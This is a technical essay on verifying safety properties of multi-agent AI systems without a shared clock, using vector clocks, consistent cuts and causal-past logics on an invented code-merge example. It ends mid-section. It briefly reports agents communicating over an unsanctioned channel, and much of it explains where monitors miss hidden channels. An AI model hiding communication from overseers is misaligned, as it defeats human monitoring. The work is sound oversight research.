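# Verifying safety properties of multi-component AI systems without a shared clock

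## Events, causal order and global states when clocks differ

A multi-component AI system is a set of separately running programs or machines, at least some of them driven by AI models, that exchange messages to carry out a joint task. The components may be language-model agents that write, test and review code, robots that patrol a site, or ordinary software services that the agents call. Each has its own memory and its own clock. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, either by proving that the design meets it or by checking what happened in a run. Most of the theory comes from distributed computing and predates language models by decades. It still applies because it concerns the order of events and the messages between components, regardless of how each component makes its decisions.

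Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, in *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems*, reserve the term "distributed system" for machines that communicate only by messages and have no common clock. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, use the strictest version of this model, which sets no limit on message delays or on the relative speeds of components. They add that even hardware with bounded delays may behave this way once layers of software run on top of it. Agents built on language models seem to be a clear example, because a model's response time varies so much between calls.

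### Requirements that span several components

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport, and Alpern and Schneider define it precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Let a run σ be an infinite sequence of states, and let σᵢ be its first i states. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is some i such that every run beginning with σᵢ also violates P. So the bad thing happens at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing later can undo it.

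The standard example of a safety property is mutual exclusion, which requires that two programs never use the same resource at once. Safety properties are checkable because a finite record is enough to show that a run broke one. "Every patch eventually gets a review", by contrast, is a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, because a review may still come however long the reviewers have been idle.

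The definition requires a single sequence of states of the whole system. A program on one machine produces such a sequence, but components on different machines each produce their own, so anyone applying the definition must first combine them.

Often a safety requirement only makes sense for the combined state of several components. *Enabling Context-awareness by Predicate Detection in Asynchronous Pervasive Computing Environments* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2013) describes robots that patrol a chemical plant looking for leaks. The robots have to pass a gateway one at a time and keep a formation that covers the whole workshop. The formation is lost when neighbouring robots can no longer detect each other. Each robot can report what it fails to detect, but whether the formation broke depends on whether those reports were true at the same time, which no robot can observe alone.

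### A merge that overlaps a failing test

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) describes several language-model agents that review a patch, a proposed change to a program. A TestRunner runs the tests, and a Committer decides whether to merge the patch into the main code. The required tests pass, but the TestRunner keeps testing and finds a fault. Two components and seven events, with invented clock readings, are enough to work through the problem.

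| Event | What happens | Reading of the component's own clock |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | TestRunner sets its status to passed | 8.80 s |
| t2 | TestRunner sends the pass to the Committer | 9.00 s |
| t3 | TestRunner sets its status to failed | 10.00 s |
| t4 | TestRunner sends the failure to the Committer | 10.25 s |
| c1 | Committer receives the pass | 9.40 s |
| c2 | Committer decides to merge | 10.30 s |
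| c3 | Committer receives the failure | 10.90 s |

Suppose the TestRunner must report every change of status, and the Committer may merge only if the latest report it has received is a pass. Both follow their rules in this run. The TestRunner reports the failure a quarter of a second after finding it, and the only report the Committer has received by c2 is a pass. But the requirement that matters applies to the two components jointly. The Committer must not merge a patch while its test status is failed, and this run appears to have broken that requirement.

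No component is faulty here. Checking its incoming messages more carefully would give the Committer no new information. Faster reporting by the TestRunner would shrink the gap between t3 and c3 but not eliminate it, because a message always takes some time to arrive.

### Why timestamps do not settle the order

Sorting the seven events by clock reading cannot establish that the Committer merged a patch that had already failed, because the times of the failure and the merge come from different clocks. The failure is recorded at 10.00 on the TestRunner's clock and the merge at 10.30 on the Committer's. If the Committer's clock runs 0.35 seconds ahead of the TestRunner's, the merge took place at 9.95 by the TestRunner's clock, before the failure. Nothing else in the record contradicts this. The pass would have arrived at 9.05 by the TestRunner's clock, 0.05 seconds after the TestRunner sent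 it, which is quick but possible.

An error of that size can occur even when the clocks are working properly. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, says a typical crystal-controlled clock has a rate error of at most one part in a million. Two such clocks that err in opposite directions can drift apart by up to about 0.17 seconds a day, so they could be 0.3 seconds apart within two days.

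Sorting by timestamp can also give an impossible order. If the Committer's clock had read half a second earlier, c1's timestamp would have been 8.90, and the pass would seem to have arrived before the TestRunner sent it at 9.00.

Many systems deal with differing clocks by synchronising them. Yang and colleagues object that synchronisation leaves some error, relies on assumptions about message delay and processing speed that may fail, and uses energy, and that the owners of different machines may not permit it. I would still use clock readings, since clocks that agree to within a known bound are enough to order events that are far enough apart in time. But a method that has to be correct whatever the clocks read needs another basis for ordering events.

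### Happened-before and concurrency

Lamport built that foundation out of what the components themselves can observe, with no reference to physical time. He defines the relation "happened before", written a → b, as the smallest relation that satisfies three conditions:

- If a and b are events of the same component and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
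- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two different events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

In the example, t1 → t2 and c1 → c2 by the order within each component, and t2 → c1 because the TestRunner sent the pass to the Committer. Chaining these gives t1 → c2, so the test pass happened before the merge. Similarly, t3 → t4 → c3. But no chain leads from t3 to c2, because the only message that leaves the TestRunner after t3 arrives at c3, after the merge decision. No chain leads from c2 to t3 either, because the Committer sends no messages, so the failure and the merge are concurrent.

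Because t3 and c2 are concurrent, neither could have affected the other. They may still have occurred seconds apart, and an outside observer with a perfect clock could tell which came first. The relation a → b means only that a could have affected b. Babaoğlu and Marzullo call this relation "causally precedes" rather than "happens before", because "happens before" suggests real time.

The relation also depends on the record including every channel through which information flowed. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a second computer. The computers have no record of the call, so they may place the friend's request first. Likewise, if an engineer saw the failed test on a screen and told the Committer's supervisor before the merge, t3 and c2 would still be concurrent according to the seven recorded events.

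Lamport then numbered events. Each component keeps a counter, raises it at every event, and sends its value with each message. A receiver moves its own counter past the value it receives. If a → b, then a always has the smaller number. With steps of one, t1 to t4 get the numbers 1 to 4, and c1, c2 and c3 get 3, 4 and 5. So t3 has 3 and c2 has 4, although neither happened before the other. A checker that has only the numbers therefore cannot tell whether the event with the smaller number happened before the other or was concurrent with it.

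### Vector clocks

Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently closed this gap in the late 1980s. Their method starts from an event's causal past, which is the event itself together with everything that happened before it. A component could in principle store that whole set and attach it to every message, but the set grows with every event. It can instead store one number per component, the count of that component's events in the causal past. This is enough because each component's events form a sequence, so if the causal past contains a component's third event, it also contains the first two.

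A vector clock is that list of numbers. Every component starts with a list of zeros and follows this rule:

- At a local event or a send, it adds 1 to its own entry. A send carries a copy of the resulting list.
- At a receipt, it takes the larger of the two values in each position, comparing its own list with the one in the message, and then adds 1 to its own entry.

With the entries in the order (T, C), for TestRunner and Committer, the seven events come out as follows.

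| Event | Calculation | Vector clock (T, C) |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | add 1 to T | (1, 0) |
| t2 | add 1 to T, send (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| t3 | add 1 to T | (3, 0) |
| t4 | add 1 to T, send (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| c1 | larger of (0, 0) and (2, 0) is (2, 0), add 1 to C | (2, 1) |
| c2 | add 1 to C | (2, 2) |
| c3 | larger of (2, 2) and (4, 0) is (4, 2), add 1 to C | (4, 3) |

For two different events a and b, a → b holds exactly when no entry of a's vector is larger than the corresponding entry of b's. The vectors of t2 and c2 are (2, 0) and (2, 2), so t2 → c2. The vector of t3 is (3, 0), so t3 has a larger T entry than c2 and c2 has a larger C entry than t3. We can therefore tell from the vectors alone that t3 and c2 are concurrent.

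The 2 in the T position of c2 means that two TestRunner events lie in the causal past of the merge decision. Bollig calls the later of them, t2, the latest visible event of the TestRunner. Nothing the TestRunner did from t3 onwards could have affected that decision. At c3 the T entry jumps from 2 to 4 because information about t3 and t4 reaches the Committer at the same time.

### Consistent cuts and the lattice of global states

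Vector clocks describe the past of one event, but a joint requirement is usually about the state of all components together. Without a shared clock, there is no common moment at which to define that state, so a cut is used instead. A cut is a set containing each component's events up to some point, possibly none. The corresponding global state consists of the state each component was in after its events in the cut.

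Only a consistent cut describes a state the system could have been in. A cut is consistent if, for every event it contains, it also contains every event that happened before that one. So if it contains the receipt of a message, it must also contain the sending. It can contain a sending without the receipt, in which case the message is in transit.

The cut {t1, t2, t3, c1, c2} is consistent because it contains t2, the send that matches its only receipt, c1. In the corresponding state, the TestRunner's status is failed, the Committer has decided to merge, and the failure report has not been sent yet.

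The cut {c1, c2} is inconsistent because it includes the Committer receiving a pass but not the TestRunner sending it. A poorly designed monitor, a program that observes a run and reports whether a property holds, could easily assemble this cut by reading the TestRunner's state just before t1 and combining it with the Committer's state just after c2. The result would look like an untested merge, a violation that never took place.

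Babaoğlu and Marzullo give an example of a false alarm involving three servers that send requests to one another. A monitor asks each server which requests it has yet to answer. From the replies, it infers a cycle in which each server is waiting for another, and it reports a deadlock. The servers were never deadlocked. One server's reply included a request that the sender had not yet sent when it gave its own reply to the monitor.

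Vector clocks let us check whether a cut is consistent by counting events. A cut is consistent if, for every component, no event in the cut has a vector entry for that component larger than the number of that component's events in the cut. The cut {c1, c2} fails because it contains no TestRunner events, but c2 has a T entry of 2. In {t1, t2, t3, c1, c2}, the counts are 3 and 2, and no vector entry exceeds the count for its component, so the cut is consistent.

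A consistent cut describes a state that the system could have been in, given everything the components recorded, but the system may never have been in it. The cut {t1, t2, t3, c1, c2} is consistent, but if the two clocks in the example agree perfectly, the true order was t3, t4, c2. In that case, the TestRunner had already sent the failure when the Committer decided, so the system was never in the state that the cut describes.

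If two cuts of a run are consistent, meaning that each contains the full past of its events, then their union and intersection are also consistent. The consistent cuts therefore form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, which means that any two have a smallest consistent cut that contains both and a largest one that both contain. Each step up the lattice adds one event, and each path from the empty cut to the full set of events is one order in which the run could have happened.

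Write (i, j) for the cut with the first i TestRunner events and the first j Committer events. At (2, 1) the Committer has just received the pass. From there the lattice allows three routes to (4, 2), where only c3 is left:

| Order of events | Cuts passed through after (2, 1) | TestRunner's status when the Committer decides |
|---|---|---|
| c2, t3, t4 | (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 2) | passed |
| t3, c2, t4 | (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2) | failed |
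| t3, t4, c2 | (3, 1), (4, 1), (4, 2) | failed |

The actual run followed one path through the lattice, but Babaoğlu and Marzullo point out that nobody inside an asynchronous system can identify which one. More detailed logging by the same components would not help unless it added messages between them or better clocks.

### Two ways to judge the run

One way to check whether the system broke its requirement is to examine the global states the run may have passed through. In some possible orders of events, the Committer decided while the test status was "passed", and in others while it was "failed". By this method, the merge may have violated the requirement, but it is not certain that it did.

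The other way is to judge the Committer's decision by the information it had at the time. The latest TestRunner event in the causal past of c2 is t2, when the status was still passed, so the decision was sound on that information. Bollig takes this view. He allows merging once the required tests have passed and until a later failure becomes visible to the Committer. He contrasts this with a monitor that reads a single log sorted by sending time. In the example, such a log has the failure report at 10.25 and the merge at 10.30, so the monitor would block the merge because of a message the Committer had not received.

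Anyone verifying a joint requirement has to choose between judging the run by the global states it may have passed through and judging each decision by the information that had reached the component at the time. Someone who has to keep broken code out of the main branch needs to judge global states, because broken code can get in even if the Committer acted reasonably. But a rule that a component must apply when it makes a decision has to refer to its causal past, since the component can only act on information that has reached it.

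## Deciding what to record: components, events and channels

The merge example specified the components, events and messages. Anyone verifying a real system has to choose them, and the choice determines which events count as having happened before others. The verdicts on the merge all depended on there being no chain from the failure (t3) to the merge decision (c2), so a record that omits a real link or adds a false one can reverse those verdicts.

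### Where one component ends

Lamport requires only that a component's events form a sequence. He notes that a single computer can count as a distributed system, with its control unit, memory and input-output channels as separate components. Component boundaries therefore need not match the boundaries between machines. An agent made up of a language model, a memory and the program that calls them can be one component, provided it does one thing at a time. If it starts two tool calls in parallel and handles each result separately, it has two sequences of events.

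Treating parallel activities as one component can create an order between them that did not exist. Suppose the TestRunner tests patches A and B in parallel but logs both in one sequence. If B's failure is logged before A's pass, the failure appears to have happened before A's merge, although no information about B ever reached the Committer. Bollig avoids this by having each reviewer handle one patch at a time. He gives simultaneous reviews separate lifelines, his word for components, or separate state for each patch.

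Defining a component too narrowly causes the opposite problem. If the agent's memory counts as a separate component, the log must include every lookup as an exchange of messages. Otherwise, nothing in the log connects what the agent learned earlier to what it did later.

The model must also include the software that coordinates the agents. In ZipperGen, the workflow framework that Bollig extends, one agent makes each branching decision, and the framework sends control messages to the agents that need to know the outcome. These control messages carry vector clocks, like the agents' own messages. A log of only the agents' own messages would omit the causal links that the control messages create.

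### What counts as one event

An event can be anything from a machine instruction to a whole subprogram, and Lamport warns in a footnote that the choice affects the order of events. For example, a computer could record a message as received when it sets an interrupt bit or when it runs the program that handles the interrupt. These choices can give different orders because computers need not handle interrupts in the order they occur. Agents have the same ambiguity, because a message may reach an agent's queue well before it enters the model's prompt.

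Information can also drop out of the prompt. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. In 2.8% of the runs, agents went back to earlier versions of their shared material after the software unexpectedly cut their context short. The causal past of a decision is therefore an upper limit on the information available to the model, and a log of the actual prompt is a closer approximation.

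A model call takes time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's operation into a read phase that captures values from shared memory, a generation phase that lasts seconds to minutes, and a write phase that commits the results. Khan's records contain both a read time and a write time.

To see why both matter, suppose the Committer's decision is a model call that takes 1.2 seconds. The Committer assembles the prompt at 10.30 on its clock, receives the failure report at 10.90, and merges at 11.50. The log could represent the call in three ways, with vector entries in the order (TestRunner, Committer).

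| How the log represents the call | Vector clock | What a checker would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One event at 10.30 | (2, 2) | The failure and the merge were concurrent, and the merge was sound on the information available |
| One event at 11.50 | (4, 3) | The Committer knew about the failure and merged anyway |
| Two events, at 10.30 and 11.50 | (2, 2) and (4, 4) | The model decided without the failure report, and the merge took effect after the report had arrived |

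Only the two-event record is accurate. It shows that the merge broke the joint requirement and that the model's input was out of date. Khan calls this pattern stale generation when the outdated value comes from shared memory. The record also suggests a repair, which is to check for new reports just before merging. An agent that calls tools in a loop needs such a pair of events for each round.

Effects on the outside world need to be recorded as separate events. In one of Khan's examples, a tool sends an email and then writes a confirmation to shared memory. The recipient can read the email immediately, but other agents cannot see the confirmation until the whole operation commits. Khan therefore records, for each operation, both the order in which the agent issued its effects and the order in which the system committed them.

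Events can also be too small. When Bollig's TestRunner starts on a new patch, it changes the patch identifier and sets the status to "pending" in a single event. If it changed the identifier first and the status afterwards, the record would include a state in which the new patch had the old patch's passing status.

### Messages, shared stores and signals

For components that communicate by messages, a suitable model is the message sequence chart. Bollig defines one as a tuple of six parts. With names in place of his two arrow symbols, it is M = (E, next, msg, kind, pid, val), where:

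- E is a finite set of events.
- next links each event to the one that follows it on the same component.
- msg links the sending of a message to its receipt.
- kind classifies each event as a local action, a receive, a choice, or a send to a named receiver.
- pid gives the component to which each event belongs.
- val gives the values of that component's variables just after each event.

The tuple has to satisfy four conditions:

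1. next only links events of the same component.
2. For each component, next arranges all its events in one sequence.
3. msg pairs each receive with exactly one send, and it never pairs a send with more than one receive. The receive belongs to the component that the send names, which must differ from the sender.
4. next and msg together contain no cycle.

In the merge example, next contains the pairs (t1, t2), (t2, t3), (t3, t4), (c1, c2) and (c2, c3), and msg contains (t2, c1) and (t4, c3). Following these links forwards gives exactly the happened-before relation. The definition allows messages to overtake one another.

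Shared memory does not fit this definition directly. If three agents read a file that a fourth has written, one send would need three receives, which condition 3 forbids. Khan instead uses an append-only log of operations, whose length serves as a clock. Each record lists the memory cells that the operation read and wrote, their values, and the length of the log at the read and at the write. A checker can then find the last write to a cell before any read of it and link the two. The method assumes one logical store. With several copies, two agents may read different values of the same cell at the same time, and Khan needs a separate model for that case.

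Another option is to keep the message sequence chart and treat each file in the store as a component, with messages for each write, read request and reply. If the whole store were a single component, and the TestRunner wrote its failure to one file before the Committer read an unrelated file, the chart would contain a chain from the failure to the merge.

The events to record also depend on how agents access shared material. Some frameworks copy an entire changed document into every agent's next prompt, so each copy works like a message. In other systems, as Parakhin describes, the prompt contains only a reference, and the agent fetches the text through a tool or retrieves fragments from a search index. In those systems, the log should include the fetch and the version the agent received, because a record of the prompt before the fetch would show only that the agent could have read the document.

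Robots need a third kind of model, because their positions keep changing between recorded events. The usual choice is a signal, which assigns a real number, such as the distance between two robots, to every moment. A log contains only samples of the signal. Suppose two robots must stay at least a metre apart, each can move at up to 1 m/s, and the log has a reading every 0.1 seconds. If two consecutive readings are both 1.05 m, the distance could have fallen to 0.95 m between them. The model should therefore include the speed limit. It should also include the accuracy of the clocks, because each robot timestamps its own readings.

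### Recording the order

A central collector that lists events as they arrive may list them in the wrong order. In Lamport's example, a component sends a request to a scheduler and then a message to a second component, which responds by sending the scheduler its own request. The second request may arrive first, although it was sent later. Similarly, the Committer's entry for receiving the pass could reach a log collector before the TestRunner's entry for sending it.

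The software that carries the messages can attach the missing information. Numbering each sender's messages has the least overhead. The numbers let the Committer recognize the failure report as the latest result even if the earlier pass arrives after it, but they don't order events from different senders. For that, the messages need vector clocks or something equivalent.

Bollig measured the overhead of full causal metadata, which in his system includes copies of the variables and partial results that a monitor needs. In his code-review workflow with four components, the metadata took up 1.2 KB per message and required 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds of processing per event. In a separate test, going from 2 to 32 components raised its size from 1.1 to 17.0 KB. The timings exclude encoding and sending messages. Still, the delay is tiny compared with a model call of several seconds, and message size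 is more likely to be the obstacle in a large system.

Vector clocks grow with the number of components. Ren, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Decoupling Correctness from Policy*, instead give every contribution a unique identifier and a list of its direct causal predecessors' identifiers. The merge decision would list c1, and c1 would list t2. They prove that the same contributions always produce the same graph, whatever order the network delivers them in. But a checker has to follow the links one at a time, and one lost report can break the chain. Ren and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but never break the recording rules. This is more plausible if ordinary software attaches the identifiers than if a language model writes them.

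Most agent logs have none of this. According to *AgentTrace* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of failures in multi-agent systems, debugging in current frameworks typically means reading logs by hand. The paper adapts tracing tools such as Jaeger and Zipkin, which were built to follow requests between software services. A plain log line with a time and the text "tests passed" does not identify which send produced a given receipt. If the TestRunner passed two patches in quick succession, nobody could reliably match each receipt to its send afterwards.

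### What a log of shared-memory calls can recover

Shared memory also limits what any log can establish. In *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (June 2026) examined two meanings of "operation A came before operation B". In real time, it means that A returned before B started. In terms of information, it means that a chain of reads and writes leads from A to B. Neither implies the other, because A may finish before B starts without any information passing between them, and operations that overlap in time may still exchange information.

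Vector clocks recover the flow of information exactly, as long as the log covers the reads and writes inside each operation. Real-time order is harder to recover because an operation's start and return are transfers of control between a program and its caller, not steps in shared memory. A monitor can only add log entries close to them, which leaves a gap between each start or return and its entry.

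The position of the monitor's entries determines which errors it can make. If it makes them outside each operation, before the start and after the return, every precedence it reports is genuine, but it can miss some. When A's final entry precedes B's first entry, A had already returned and B had not yet started, so A finished before B started. If the monitor makes its entries inside the operation, after the start and before the return, it catches every genuine precedence but can report false ones. Here is an invented example of each error, with A as the TestRunner's write to a file and B as the Committer's read.

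| Position of the entries | A returns | A's final entry | B starts | B's first entry | Monitor's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 10.04 | 10.07 | 10.05 | 10.03 | A did not precede B | A preceded B |
| Inside | 10.05 | 10.03 | 10.04 | 10.06 | A preceded B | A and B overlapped |

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that no placement removes both errors. Components can run at any speed relative to one another, so A's return and B's start can fall within overlapping gaps between log entries. Swapping the order of these two events changes the correct answer but not the log, so any monitor must give the same answer in both cases. The proof already assumes that the monitor knows the exact order of its own entries, so more precise logging would not help.

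A monitor can still be useful if it misses some precedences. Rodríguez and colleagues ran three monitors with outside entries on a deliberately faulty queue. One found the fault in every run even with few threads, and another did so with 16 or more threads. They also suggest that the same limit explains why some tracing tools report false dependencies and others miss real ones, since tools such as Google's Dapper record only the entry and exit of each service call.

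In the merge example, outside entries are better for showing that the Committer started reading after the failure was already in the file. Inside entries are better when no such case can be missed and there is time to investigate false alarms. But the timing is often unnecessary. If every write gives the file a new version number and every read returns that number, the log shows which write the Committer read.

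### A shared file outside the model

The limit above concerns accesses that are visible to a monitor, but a channel missing from the model is a more serious problem. Cheriton and Skeen point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* that a message system detects only message events. Notes on their paper from MIT CSAIL (2013) give an example of a channel outside the message system, in which processes all write to a shared database.

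In a variant of the merge example, the TestRunner also records failures in a results file. It sets its status to "failed" at t3, writes the failure to the file in a new event, w, and then sends its report at t4 as before. The Committer reads the file in a new event, r, between c1 and c2, and finds the failure. It merges anyway, perhaps because its prompt includes an instruction to rely on the TestRunner's messages.

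The link from w to r works like a message. The TestRunner's vector at w is (4, 0) and the Committer's vector before r is (2, 1), so r gets (4, 2) and the merge decision gets (4, 3). The verdicts depend on how much of this information the log contains.

| What the log contains | Vector of t3 | Vector of c2 | Judged by possible global states | Judged by the Committer's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
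| Messages only | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | Violation possible | Sound |
| Messages, w and r, but no link between w and r | (3, 0) | (2, 3) | Violation possible | Sound |
| Messages, w and r, and the link | (3, 0) | (4, 3) | Violation certain | Unsound |

The link gives the order t3 → w → r → c2, so the Committer merges after the failure in every possible order of events. Recording both file accesses without the link leaves the verdicts unchanged, because the log still allows the order r, c2, t3, w, t4, in which the Committer reads the failure before the TestRunner has written it.

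A missing link can also cause a false alarm. Suppose instead that the Committer merges while the status is "passed" and notes the merge in the file. The TestRunner reads the note, runs another test on the merged code, and finds a fault. The merge certainly came before the failure, so the system met its requirement. If the recording omits the file, the merge and the failure look concurrent, and a checker of global states reports a possible violation.

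Files are only one such channel. Two agents may share a tool that stores results and returns them to later callers. A robot may use its camera to see another robot leave a gateway, then drive through without exchanging a message. Designers may also be unaware that a channel exists. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a case found in August in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

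Lamport gives two remedies for the problem in his telephone example. In the first, the caller tells the friend the timestamp of the first request, so that the friend can ask for a later one. For the results file, the TestRunner would store its vector clock next to the status, and the Committer would merge that vector into its own when it reads the file, as it does when it receives a message. The second remedy is to use sufficiently accurate physical clocks. This may be the only option in the gateway case, since a camera image of a departing robot has no vector clock attached.

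### Checks that expose a bad model

A program can find some faults in the record by checking its structure directly against the four conditions on a message sequence chart. A receive without a send means a report is missing or the message came from something outside the model. A cycle means at least one link is wrong, most likely one that matches a receive with the wrong message.

The contents of the record can also reveal missing channels. One of Khan's detectors flags any read that returned a value no other logged operation had yet written to that cell. Khan uses it to find operations that relied on work the system later cancelled, but a missing channel can trigger it too. If the log of the merge example contained r but not w, no logged write would account for the "failed" that the Committer read. Reads of initial values trigger the same warning, so the log should record each initial value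 as a write.

Agents' outputs can also reveal unrecorded channels. If the Committer's output names the failing test while its vector still shows only two TestRunner events, the name probably reached it by an unrecorded route, but a language model might also have guessed it. To rule out guessing, a tester can place a long random string in the TestRunner's private memory and search the other components' prompts and outputs for it. A match proves that a channel exists, but the search would miss a channel that carries only summaries.

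An independent list of what each component touched is more thorough. Operating systems can log the files a program opens and the network connections it makes. If two components use the same file or service and at least one of them can change it, it is a possible channel and belongs in the model unless someone can show that nothing passes through it. These logs do not cover the physical world, where somebody has to work out what each robot can sense of the others.

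The simplest way to test whether events are the right size is to compute the verdict twice, placing each model call first at its start and then at its end. The verdicts differed for the 1.2-second decision, so that call needs two events.

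## Writing the property over global states or over a component's past

Even when the record contains the right events and links, the rule "do not merge a failing candidate" still has to be stated precisely. A candidate is a specific version of the patch proposed for merging. The merge can be judged by the possible global states or by the Committer's information, and "failing" means something different in each case. A run can satisfy either of the resulting properties while violating the other.

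### Possibly and definitely

If "failing" refers to the TestRunner's actual state, forbidding merged ∧ failed, where ∧ means "and", is too broad. This condition describes a main branch with a known fault, which is a different problem from an improper merge. In the merge example, it is true in the last cut, which every possible order of events reaches. It would also be true if the Committer had merged properly and the TestRunner had found the fault a week later.

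To express "while", the formula needs an interval. Suppose the Committer logs the end of the merge as a new event d, between c2 and c3, and has a variable called merging that is true from c2 until d. The condition to forbid is then

Φ = merging ∧ (status = failed).

Because nobody knows which path the run took through the lattice, Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, replace the question of whether Φ was ever true with two that the record can answer:

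- Possibly Φ holds if some path through the lattice contains a cut in which Φ is true.
- Definitely Φ holds if every path through the lattice contains such a cut.

Every consistent cut lies on some path, so "possibly Φ" holds if Φ is true in at least one consistent cut. "Definitely Φ" holds if every path passes through a cut in which Φ is true, though different paths may pass through different cuts. Cooper and Marzullo give an example with two components in which only two consistent cuts contain exactly seven events. Each step along a path adds one event, so every path passes through one of those two cuts. If Φ is true in both, "definitely Φ" holds.

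In the merge example, t1 and t2 come first and c3 comes last, and the five events between them can interleave in ten ways. Nine of these orders pass through a cut in which the Committer is merging and the status is "failed". In the tenth, the merge ends before the test fails. So "possibly Φ" holds and "definitely Φ" does not. The ten orders need not be equally likely, so the nine-to-one ratio is not a probability.

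The answer changes if the failure report arrives before the merge finishes, because c3 then comes before d. Every order now has a moment just before d when the Committer is still merging and the test has already failed, which makes definitely Φ true.

For a safety property, these answers translate directly into verdicts. The verdict is a violation if definitely Φ holds, no violation if possibly Φ does not hold, and unknown otherwise. How to treat an unknown depends on the purpose of the check. Cooper and Marzullo, writing about debugging, argue that if Φ describes an erroneous state, "possibly Φ" almost certainly indicates a bug, even if this particular run avoided it. That is a good reason to fix the design but a weak reason to revert a merge. Yang and colleagues use "possibly" for an alarm that should sound if all the robots in a workshop may have detected a leak at the same time. This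 seems right, since a needless evacuation does less harm than a missed leak.

Cooper and Marzullo warn that "definitely" will detect nothing without communication. This is clearly true for conditions that hold only for a while, because without messages one component's interval could always have ended before the other's began.

They also define "currently Φ" to mean that Φ is true now. To report this reliably, a monitor has to delay any component that is about to make Φ false, and the delay may change the behaviour the monitor is meant to observe.

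### Temporal formulas when a run has many orders

Some requirements can be violated without any single state being bad. Yang and colleagues also require their robots to pass a gateway in the order R1, R2, R3, and checking this means comparing states at different times. Cooper and Marzullo acknowledge that formulas about histories can express more than conditions on a single state, but consider the formulas harder to use.

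The usual language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas describe one sequence of states. Xφ means that φ holds in the next state, and Gφ means that φ holds in every state from here on. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds in every state before that. With LTL, the merge rule no longer needs the extra event d:

G((¬merged ∧ X merged) → status ≠ failed).

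In words, whenever the next step is the merge, the test status is not "failed" (¬ means "not").

Without a shared clock, though, a run corresponds to many sequences. Massart and Meuter, in *Efficient online monitoring of Ltl properties for asynchronous distributed systems*, require every sequence compatible with the recorded order to satisfy the formula. The merge example fails this test because t3 may have come before c2, and it fails the test for the negated formula because c2 may have come before t3. Both can fail even though each individual sequence satisfies either the formula or its negation. A monitor that reports a violation whenever some order breaks the rule therefore reports possible violations as certain ones.

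Some LTL formulas have the same truth value for every possible order of a run's events. The merge rule would be one of them if messages always determined the order of test results and merges, but they do not. One could instead use a logic designed for partial orders, but Genon, Massart and Meuter argue in *Monitoring Distributed Controllers* that validating distributed control systems calls for LTL on sequences. The drawback is computation time. Massart and Meuter report that their checking problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

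### Formulas over a component's past

If "failing" depends on the information available to the Committer, the formula has to be evaluated at a particular event and depend only on that event's causal past. *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004) introduced past-time distributed temporal logic (PT-DTL) for this purpose. Each formula belongs to one component and can refer to the most recent states of other components within that component's causal past. Francalanza and colleagues describe the logic as a way to express the knowledge of particular agents.

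Bollig adapts PT-DTL to the branch and loop conditions of agent workflows. His version, Causal Past Logic (CPL), has this grammar, in which x is a variable, A is a component and p is any test on data values, such as equality:

```
t ::= x | @A.x
α ::= p(t1, ..., tn)
φ ::= α | @A(φ) | Y φ | φ1 S φ2 | φ1 ∧ φ2 | φ1 ∨ φ2 | ¬φ
```

PT-DTL has counterparts of both @ forms, which Sen and colleagues call remote expressions and remote formulas. At an event e of some component, the parts of a CPL formula have these meanings:

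- x is the value of the component's own variable x just after e.
- @A.x is the value of x at the latest visible event of A.
- @A(φ) holds if some event of A is visible and φ holds at the latest one.
- Y φ ("previous") holds if the component has an event before e and φ held at the one immediately before.
- φ1 S φ2 ("since") holds if φ2 held at some event of the component, at or before e, and φ1 has held at every event of the component after that one, up to and including e.

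"Previous" and "since" move along the events of one component, and only @ moves to another, so the order in which a formula combines them matters. At c3, when the Committer receives the failure, the formula @TestRunner(Y status = passed) moves to t4 and then back to t3, where the status is already "failed", so it is false. The formula Y @TestRunner(status = passed) first steps back to c2. The latest TestRunner event visible from there is t2, where the status was "passed", so the formula is true. This second formula describes what the Committer could have known one step earlier, and nothing that arrives later can change that.

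The two logics differ when a component has no visible events yet. PT-DTL assumes that every component knows the others' initial values. In CPL the value is undefined, and any basic condition that uses it is false, so two negations that look equivalent can have different truth values. Before any TestRunner event is visible, @TestRunner.status ≠ failed is false, but ¬(@TestRunner.status = failed) is true. A Committer that relied on the version with ¬ could merge an untested candidate.

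### The merge guard, term by term

Bollig's full workflow includes a Security agent, which scans the candidate for vulnerabilities. A separate Orchestrator sends the Committer a merge proposal, and the Committer stores the proposed version in its variable candidate. Then it evaluates this guard:

```
  @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
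∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)
```

The TestRunner's status can be "pending", "checking", "passed" or "failed". "Passed" means the candidate has cleared the required tests, but the status may then change to "checking" while the TestRunner runs additional tests. The status returns to "pending" with each new candidate.

An invented history shows why the guard needs each of its terms. The TestRunner tests version A and then version B, and the Orchestrator has proposed B. Each row gives the result if that row's event is the latest one visible to the Committer, assuming the Security agent has cleared B.

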